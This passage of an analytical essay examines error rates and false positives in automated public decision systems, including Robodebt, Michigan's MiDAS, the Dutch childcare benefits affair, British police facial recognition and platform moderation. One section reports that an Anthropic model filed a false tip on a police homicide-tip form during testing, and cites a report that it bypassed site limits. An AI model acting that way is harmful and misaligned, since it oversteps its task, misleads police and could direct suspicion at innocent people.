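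The government used this method to claim at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Early reports put the error rate at 20%, or around 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week (Bushell-Embling, 2017, *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system*). By the legal standard, the error rate for debts based on averaging was 100%, because the government eventually admitted that none of them had a proper legal basis. Some of these people had probably been overpaid, but averaging could not establish who or by how much.

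Recipients had to disprove the debts. In 2017 the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system had shifted complicated fact-finding "from the department to the individual", according to The Guardian's *Centrelink debt scandal* (2017). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how a debt had arisen and at times gave no phone number. The inquiry also heard evidence that officials refused to review debts unless people produced payslips or bank statements, which could be years old.

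People who appealed to a tribunal could win, but their victories helped almost nobody else. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, a minister cites the inquiry's count of 424 cases in which the tribunal ruled that the use of averaging was wrong, or about one for every thousand people with a debt. From March 2017, one tribunal member, Terry Carney, gave detailed reasons why the method was unlawful. The department could have appealed to a higher tier of the tribunal, where the cases would have become public, but it did not. The Canberra Times quotes the inquiry's finding that officials "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on.

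The manager of the branch that handled appeals had not read the key ruling. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year (The New Daily, 2023). That works out to about 33 decisions per person, so the branch had enough staff to notice a pattern if anyone had been assigned to look for one.

Outside reviewers did not catch the central mistake either. The acting ombudsman criticized the system's planning and testing in 2017 but called it "capable of accurately calculating the debt", according to Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017). It could do so only if the agency had a person's income for each fortnight. The Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was pleased with the department's "significant progress" on his office's recommendations several months before the government stopped raising debts from averages alone.

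The government later reduced the averaged debts to zero, and a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023. Evidence from that inquiry led the Federal Court to set aside the first settlement with the victims and approve a larger one (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it had recovered.

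The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the welfare agency bring tribunal cases with significant legal or policy issues to senior officials, and that it stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. The first recommendation could help far more people than faster appeals. Suppose one faulty rule causes 40% of the benefit agency's false positives, or 39,600. Appeals would correct about 3,170 of them. If the agency traced those appeals to the rule and reopened every claim it had affected, it could correct the other 36,400.

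### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, looked for fraud in unemployment claims and imposed penalties. From October 2013 to August 2015, it decided many cases with no human involvement. It used fixed rules, not machine learning. One rule spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across the weeks of that quarter, so a person who had worked for part of the quarter and claimed benefits for the rest seemed to have been earning while claiming.

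Ordinary differences in bookkeeping could also look like fraud. Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but the employer reported what she had earned each week, so the figures didn't match. She needed a year and a half to clear her name, and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

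The state began to check its own findings after federal officials, including the Michigan congressman Sander Levin, raised concerns. It first reviewed 22,427 cases that the computer had decided and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades (2017). In the full review, the agency examined 62,784 findings of fraud that nobody had appealed and reversed about 44,100, or 70%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

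These percentages are false discovery rates, so they do not measure what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused. The agency found that most of these people had received benefits they were not owed but had not intended to cheat. In many other cases the finding was overturned because the evidence was inadequate, which leaves open what the claimant had done. But the penalties were for fraud, and the agency could not support most of its fraud accusations.

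Only 4,955 MiDAS cases from the period, about 7% of the total, ended in an appeal. A state audit found that fraud findings were upheld in only 8% of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). If the other 92% of the 4,955 succeeded, appeals overturned about 7% of all the findings, when about 72% were wrong. The number of reversals therefore understated the errors, although the high success rate of appeals was a clear sign of a problem.

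A second audit found that in 2014 the agency had not properly notified many of the people it accused, so they could not appeal in time. The state eventually refunded about $21 million. A separate $20 million settlement took almost nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters over their childcare allowances, and machine learning played a part. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for risk, and one factor in the score was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked the highest-scoring applications, but the system did not show them why a score was high. The model picked out only some of the victims, while others came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they had used.

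The harshest part of the affair was a legal rule that people applied. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, or who had left out a signature, might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so appeals did not correct the mistake. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament exposed the affair, and the government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". The number of victims does not give an error rate without the number of parents the authority investigated.

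### Human review before anyone loses money

The benefit agency could instead have a caseworker check each flag before it stops a payment. If caseworkers caught only half of the 99,000 wrong flags, they would spare 49,500 people a missed payment, which is over six times the number of wrong flags corrected on appeal.

Michigan reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. The investigators probably helped, but the comparison is rough because the cases they received may have differed from the rest. An error rate of 44% is still very high for decisions that a person has looked at.

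The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged wages over a quarter. More careful staff would still have made these mistakes if they accepted averaging as proof. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new, which it might have learned earlier by phoning. In 7.5%, the relevant information had arrived after the decision and sat on file.

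An agency can also claim more human review than it provides. Michigan claimed that a person had checked every automatic fraud flag since August 2015. Michigan Public (2016) reported that many people involved in the process doubted this, and a lawyer for claimants said the state was still deciding cases automatically.

When the software is usually right, reviewers get used to agreeing with it and stop looking closely, which psychologists call automation complacency. A caseworker who spends 20 minutes on each flag can review 24 in an eight-hour day. About 13 of those are wrong at the current setting, and about two at the stricter setting. If only one flag in a thousand were wrong, she would see a mistake about once every two months.

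*Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about staff missing the mistakes of mostly accurate AI models. An earlier experiment measured how large this effect can be. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%. The experiment shows that people defer to software. It doesn't show how their attention fades over months of agreeing with a good system, because wrong suggestions were far more common than they would be in such a system.

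Complacent caseworkers can cancel much of the benefit of better software. Suppose caseworkers catch 80% of the 99,000 wrong flags, which leaves 19,800. Engineers then reduce the wrong flags to 9,900, but the caseworkers grow complacent and catch only 10%, which leaves 8,910. The software makes 90% fewer mistakes, but the number of people wronged falls by only 55%. The agency should still adopt the better software, but it should not assume that its caseworkers will perform as well as they did in the trial.

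Review, like an audit, works best when the caseworker seeks fresh evidence and reaches her own view before she sees the score. She also needs enough time for each case and the authority to overrule the software without having to justify it to a manager who wants fewer delays. Planting mistakes among her cases can test how many she catches. If reviewers overrule 1% of flags and an audit finds that 8% of flags are wrong, the reviewers are missing most of the mistakes.

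### Whether people would rather prevent mistakes or fix them

The public seems to care more about false positives once they have happened. *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice* (Rude and Shaddy, 2024) reports six experiments with 3,484 American adults. In the first, some participants read about a planned policy that would punish ten people who did not deserve it and fail to punish ten who did. They chose which of these two mistakes to prevent. Others read that the policy had already made both mistakes, and they chose which one to fix.

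The researchers repeated the test with policies that reward people, where a mistake means leaving out someone deserving or rewarding someone undeserving. The second experiment used more realistic cases, such as pay cuts for poor work, insurance discounts for safe driving and fines for wasting water in a drought. The table shows the share of choices that favored the innocent or deserving people.

| | Preventing a future mistake | Fixing a past mistake |
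|---|---|---|
| Punishments, first experiment | 40% | 71% |
| Punishments, second experiment | 47% | 87% |
| Rewards, first experiment | 54% | 82% |
| Rewards, second experiment | 43% | 86% |

Rude and Shaddy think this is because people can more easily imagine being an innocent driver who has already paid too much than one who might. In a later experiment, participants found the wronged people more vivid after the event, and this statistically accounted for part of the pattern. Another possible reason is that people were judging the remedy as well as the mistake. Going back to punish someone who has escaped can seem petty or unfair in a way that catching him at the time does not.

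The pattern is the same whether stopping a benefit counts as a punishment or as withholding something people deserve. An official who consults the public before launch will hear more support for catching fraudsters than she will after the software has made mistakes. UCLA Anderson Review quotes the researchers' suggestion that policies closer to what people want after the event might have more public support. Rude and Shaddy take no position on whether the shift in preferences is a mistake.

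The two sets of answers seem incompatible, since the same number of people suffer the same mistakes in each version. The answers given afterwards seem the better guide to how bad a false positive is, because participants had the victims more clearly in mind. An agency could therefore ask itself, before launch, what it would say to 99,000 honest people whose payments it had already stopped. But the preference for fixing mistakes is a poor reason to rely on appeals, which fix only 8% of the false positives under the assumptions above.

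### Mistakes that nobody notices

People can't appeal a mistake they don't know about. On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic was testing its model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police website that collects tips on unsolved murders, the model filled in the form as someone who might have information about a killing. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). They then found the tip, which had never reached them, marked as spam in the website's records.

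The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives a more worrying explanation, that Anthropic itself did not find out for more than two months. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the effects of this and similar incidents as minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

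We can't tell from one false tip how often such mistakes happen, and a spam filter is an unreliable safeguard against them. If the tip had named a suspect and got past the filter, detectives could have spent 81 days investigating an innocent person with no reason to doubt their source.

When a policy decides many cases, the number of victims grows each day a fault goes unnoticed. If claims arrive evenly through the year, the benefit system at its current setting would wrongly flag about 22,000 people in 81 days. MiDAS decided cases on its own for 22 months, and Robodebt ran for almost five years. The agency could limit the damage by starting with 1% of claims and checking every flag before acting on any of them. This would produce about 1,890 flags, about 990 of them wrong, and checking them at 20 minutes each would take 630 hours.

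## Deciding who sets the limit and how it is enforced

Every system that makes decisions has an error rate, even if no official approved it. Someone, often an engineer, chose the settings that produce it.

The choice begins during training. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, summarizes work by the philosopher Koray Karaca, who distinguishes training that counts all errors equally from training that gives some errors more weight. The person building the model chooses the weights, and counting all errors equally is one such choice. Acting whenever the predicted probability exceeds 50%, a common default in classification software, also weights both kinds of error equally. Even if its staff disagree, an agency that keeps this default treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed fraudster.

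### Whether experts can leave the choice to others

Philosophers use the term inductive risk for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. In 1953 Richard Rudner argued that this danger makes value judgments part of science itself. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. In a passage that Silk quotes, Rudner wrote that how sure we need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be".

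Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report that a hypothesis is 90% probable and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 90% has accepted that 90% is the right figure, and she could be wrong about that too.

In 2000 Heather Douglas argued that scientists also make value judgments earlier, when they decide what their evidence is. She cited research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists who examined the same liver slides disagreed about which showed malignant tumors. Calling the doubtful slides malignant raises the risk of exaggerating the danger but lowers the risk of missing it.

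Jeffrey's reply works well for the threshold, because engineers can give officials a list of possible thresholds, with the false positives and misses to expect at each, and leave the choice to them. It works less well for the earlier choices. Suppose the software cannot distinguish between 1,000 benefit claims. Of the claimants, 620 lied, 300 misread the form, and 80 made no mistake. If the training data label the 300 misread forms as fraud, the software will give all 1,000 claims a 92% probability of fraud, and an agency with a threshold of 91% will stop every one. If the data label those 300 as honest, the probability will be 62% and the agency will stop none.

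Engineers can't avoid this choice by reporting probabilities, because the probabilities depend on it. But they can tell officials that the choice exists and show them the results under both definitions.

### What courts and lawmakers have required

Under American constitutional law, courts weigh errors against the cost of avoiding them. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. It weighed how much he stood to lose, how far extra safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what those safeguards would cost the government. It decided that a hearing afterwards was enough.

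The two sides disagreed about the error rate because they used different denominators. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people took to a hearing. The Court preferred to count reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% after leaving out mistakes that an earlier review had corrected. Both lower figures treat every unchallenged denial as correct, so they understate the errors in the same way as the benefit agency's overturn rate.

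The Court's test is useful for judging a particular safeguard. Suppose the benefit agency could phone every claimant flagged at its stricter setting for $20 a call and catch half the mistakes. It would spend $1.3 million to spare 2,475 people a wrongly stopped claim. That is about $525 each, far less than the $20,000 of harm assumed for each such claim. But the test doesn't determine how many errors are too many once every worthwhile safeguard is in place.

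A lower court considered a numerical limit in the same year. The federal government and the states shared the cost of a welfare program for poor families, and the federal government planned to withhold money from any state in which more than 3% of payments went to ineligible families or more than 5% were overpayments. In *State of Maryland v. Mathews* (Green, 1976), Judge June Green accepted that the government could set a tolerance of this kind, because eliminating every error was "totally unrealistic". Applicants had to answer 100 or more questions, and caseworkers had to work out details like how much of a child's babysitting money to count.

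Green nevertheless struck down the 3% and 5% limits because officials had set them without any study, relying only on the Secretary's belief that states could meet them and the public would accept them. A later study by consultants recommended a temporary limit of 9% for overpayments, and in the first half of 1975 only two states were within 5%. An internal memo shows that officials held meetings to make sure the consultants gave no opinion on using error rates to impose penalties, so as not to weaken the government's legal case. The agency then revoked the rule retroactively, according to HHS's *Maryland Department of Human Resources, DAB No. 358* (1982).

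Green was right to require evidence, but the evidence she considered was mostly about what states could achieve. If every state were careless, that kind of evidence would support a loose limit. A limit should also be based on how much harm the errors do.

The EU's Court of Justice has tolerated a very high false discovery rate where a person checks each result. In 2022 it ruled on the automated checks of air passengers' records (case C-817/19). Individual reviews had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the checks in 2018 and 2019 (about 83%) were wrong matches. The Court upheld the system, subject to strict conditions, partly because officers had to review each match before acting on it. It also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria without human review. The judgment sets no maximum false discovery rate.

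The EU's AI Act doesn't set a numerical limit on errors. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, which include those that public authorities use to decide eligibility for benefits, to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". Suppliers must state in the instructions for use what the level is and how they measured it. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it for such systems, to December 2027 at the latest. Under the Act's wording, the supplier chooses a level first, and a regulator or court can object later.

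### Error limits backed by money

Congress returned to financial penalties in 2025, this time for food aid. The federal government has paid the full cost of food benefits, but from fiscal year 2028 a state with a payment error rate of 6% or more will generally have to pay part of it. The state's share is 5% of the cost at error rates from 6% up to 8%, 10% at rates from 8% up to 10%, and 15% above that. The national error rate in 2024 was about 10.9%.

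This rate adds overpayments and underpayments to people who receive aid, but leaves out eligible families whom a state wrongly refuses. A caseworker might therefore raise her state's error rate by approving a doubtful application, but not by refusing it. The welfare rule that Green struck down created a similar incentive, because states lost money only for overpaying families or paying ineligible ones, even though auditors also measured underpayments.

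The steps also make small differences very expensive. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, an increase in the error rate from 5.9% to 6% would cost the state $100 million, and chance alone could produce that increase. Suppose, for simplicity, that the error rate counts cases instead of dollars. If a state gets 5.5% of its cases wrong and auditors sample 1,000 cases, they will find an error rate of at least 6% about a quarter of the time.

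Penalties can also discourage honest measurement, because states that will lose money for every error they report have less reason to look for errors. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, estimated that the earlier welfare program paid out more than $900 million in error in 1978, but it warned that fiscal sanctions set federal and state governments against each other.

### Who chose the threshold for British police

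The history of British police facial recognition shows what can happen when the people who want more matches also control the threshold. Police make about 25,000 searches a month, each comparing a photo of an unknown person with some 19 million custody photos, according to an official *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results.

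| Face-match threshold | Right person found, per 1,000 searches for people in the database | Wrong person returned, per 1,000 searches for people not in the database |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds the right person in less than one more of every hundred searches for people who are in the database, but it returns a wrong person in about 30 more of every hundred searches for people who are not. At 0.80, searches for black women who were not in the database returned a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for black men. The person at risk from a false match is someone in the database who resembles the person in the search photo, usually someone from the same demographic group.

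Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the match threshold enough to reduce the bias significantly. They reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

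That fall doesn't show the higher threshold was a mistake. In the tests, searches found 92% of the people in the database even at a threshold of 0.90. If police photos were as clear as the test photos, a match rate of 14% would mean only about 15% of searches were for people in the database. Roughly three-quarters of the possible matches at the lower threshold would then have been false. But images from security cameras are often poor, so the higher threshold may also have lost many correct matches. To justify the reversal, the police needed to find out how many of the lost leads were correct, which they couldn't learn from a count of leads.

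The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to tell the reporters which threshold was in use. According to the official summary, over 99% of people are found at the operational setting, which in the tests required a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. The real database is about a hundred times larger than the test database, so each search has more chances to produce a false match.

People who might have objected to the lower threshold learned about the bias late. Ministers knew in October 2024, according to a government answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, but the test results were not public until December 2025. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

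Officials defended the system by pointing out that trained staff review every match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found weaknesses in that safeguard, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some investigators didn't know that a match was only a lead, and some acted on matches without enough further checks. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police have questioned by mistake.

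The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises independent tests for bias and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. It also describes a new algorithm without bias, which forces can adopt from 2027. These are improvements, but the announcement doesn't specify who will choose the threshold. Forces currently choose their own for live cameras. South Wales Police requires "a full rationale" before anyone sets the threshold below 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. This rule is useful because it makes someone explain the choice before acting on it, and other forces could easily copy it.

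### Which way platforms choose to err

Social media companies make similar choices about far more cases. In *Governing Online Speech* (2021), the legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued that platforms moderating at such a scale will inevitably make mistakes, so they should decide openly which kind they prefer for each type of content. People arguing about whether one post should have stayed up can overlook that a rule lenient enough to spare it might also have left up a thousand threats.

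In 2020, when the pandemic kept many of its human reviewers at home, YouTube relied more on software and chose to remove too much rather than too little in sensitive areas such as violent extremism and child safety. In the second quarter it removed about 11.4 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the first. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%, though people appealed against only 3% of removals.

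Meta moved in the other direction in January 2025, announcing that it would raise the confidence threshold its software had to meet before removing posts and focus the software on serious violations. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that it would catch less harmful material as a result. The company later reported that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half within a few months, while bullying and harassment on Facebook had risen from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08%. This may well be a good trade-off, but Meta both made the choice and measured its effects.

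The EU's Digital Services Act now requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is and how often it may be wrong. The first reports in a common format were due in early 2026. Platforms can still choose which kind of error they prefer, and even in a common format their figures won't be comparable if one company counts only successful appeals as errors and another audits a random sample of posts.

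### Caps, liability and disclosure

A numerical cap is easy to understand and to check. It has to cover both kinds of error, because the operator can meet a cap on one kind by making more of the other. It should also limit the number of errors, since a cap on the rate alone lets the total grow with the number of claims.

If operators are liable for their mistakes, no official has to choose an acceptable error rate. Compensating every victim would make the benefit agency's current setting too expensive to keep. But an agency pays only the victims who prove that it wronged them. If 8% of victims do, at $20,000 each, the agency pays $158 million and still comes out $22 million ahead, while causing nearly $2 billion of harm.

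Even this weak form of liability favors the stricter setting, under which the agency would pay about $8 million and save $120 million. But if fewer than about 3% of victims receive compensation, the current setting leaves the agency with more money. One remedy is to estimate the number of mistakes with a random audit and charge the agency for all of them, whether or not the victims come forward. The money could go into a fund for finding and compensating victims. Officials don't pay such charges themselves, so liability probably influences a company more than a government agency.

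Publishing error rates is cheaper than either method, but operators often object that disclosure would help people cheat or reveal trade secrets. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* argues that regulators should not accept these claims without question, because an operator may also want secrecy to hide careless or biased design. For example, police departments will complain to a supplier if its software misses a crime, but people it wrongly flags have no influence over the supplier. A supplier that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to tolerate false positives.

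The article proposes that operators of important systems should have to publish an "error profile", meaning the rates of both kinds of error for each group of people. If one kind of error is much more common, or if errors fall mainly on one group, the operator would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. An imbalance is not always wrong, since refusing food aid to a family that needs it, for example, is almost certainly worse than giving it to one that doesn't.

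Error rates reveal very little about how to cheat. A fraudster who learns that the benefit system misses 40% of fraud still doesn't know which 40%. Publishing the rate might tempt a few more people to try, but secrecy does more harm because it leaves nobody outside the agency able to object to its errors. The agency can share details that would help a fraudster with an auditor alone, such as which bank records the software never checks.

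Even detailed published figures can falsely reassure readers. The British government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold, the number of faces seen and the incorrect alert rate for each use of the cameras. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, the cameras scanned 2,038 faces and produced no alerts, so the table gives an incorrect alert rate of zero. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 680. The table also has no column for people on the watchlist whom the cameras failed to recognize.

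None of these methods settles how much worse one kind of error is than the other. That depends on what the state owes people, so elected representatives should decide it for public agencies. Engineers can then work out the threshold. Voters may care little about a small group that faces most of the errors, so the people affected need a direct part in the decision. Before proposing its new law, the British government surveyed 3,920 adults and separately consulted under-represented groups, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). The best arrangement is probably a cap that elected representatives approve and an independent auditor checks, with charges for each estimated mistake. It would need published figures detailed enough for outsiders to challenge.

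### A model error statement

The benefit agency could publish the following statement each year if it adopted the stricter setting. The audit results, the figures for each group and the limit are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Stopping payment on every claim the software flags |
| Person responsible | A named official with the power to switch the software off |
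| Volume | 10 million claims a year, with new approval needed for any increase |
| Meaning of fraud | A deliberate false statement; misreading the form does not count |
| Cost ratio | 10, set by the legislature; above about 12, the policy does more harm than no screening |
| Honest claims stopped | About 4,950 (likely range 4,300 to 5,600), or 0.05% of honest claims and 7.6% of stopped claims |
| Fraudulent claims missed | About 40,000 (likely range 32,000 to 50,000), or 40% of fraudulent claims |
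| Method of measurement | Random audit of 3,000 stopped and 20,000 unflagged claims, using evidence the software did not have |
| Differences between groups | Honest claims stopped: 0.10% for self-employed people, 0.025% for employees |
| Repeated errors | 12 honest people stopped two years running; chance alone would produce two or three |
| Comparison | 89,500 units of harm, against 100,000 with no screening and about 2 million with average caseworkers |
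| Corrections | 396 mistakes corrected on appeal, after three months on average; about 4,554 uncorrected |
| Limit | 6,000 honest claims stopped in a year |
| Enforcement | An independent auditor suspends the software if the top of the likely range exceeds the limit |

At 20 minutes per claim, the audit would take about 7,700 hours, which is about a year's work for four full-time staff. The agency would have a reason to pay for it, because the limit applies to the top of the range. If the agency audited only 300 stopped claims and found 23 honest ones, its best estimate would barely change, but the top of the range would rise to about 6,900 and the auditor would have to suspend the software.

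The entry for corrections would probably be the hardest to defend in public, because the agency would be admitting that it had wrongly stopped payments to more than 4,500 people and knew only the few whom the audit happened to identify.
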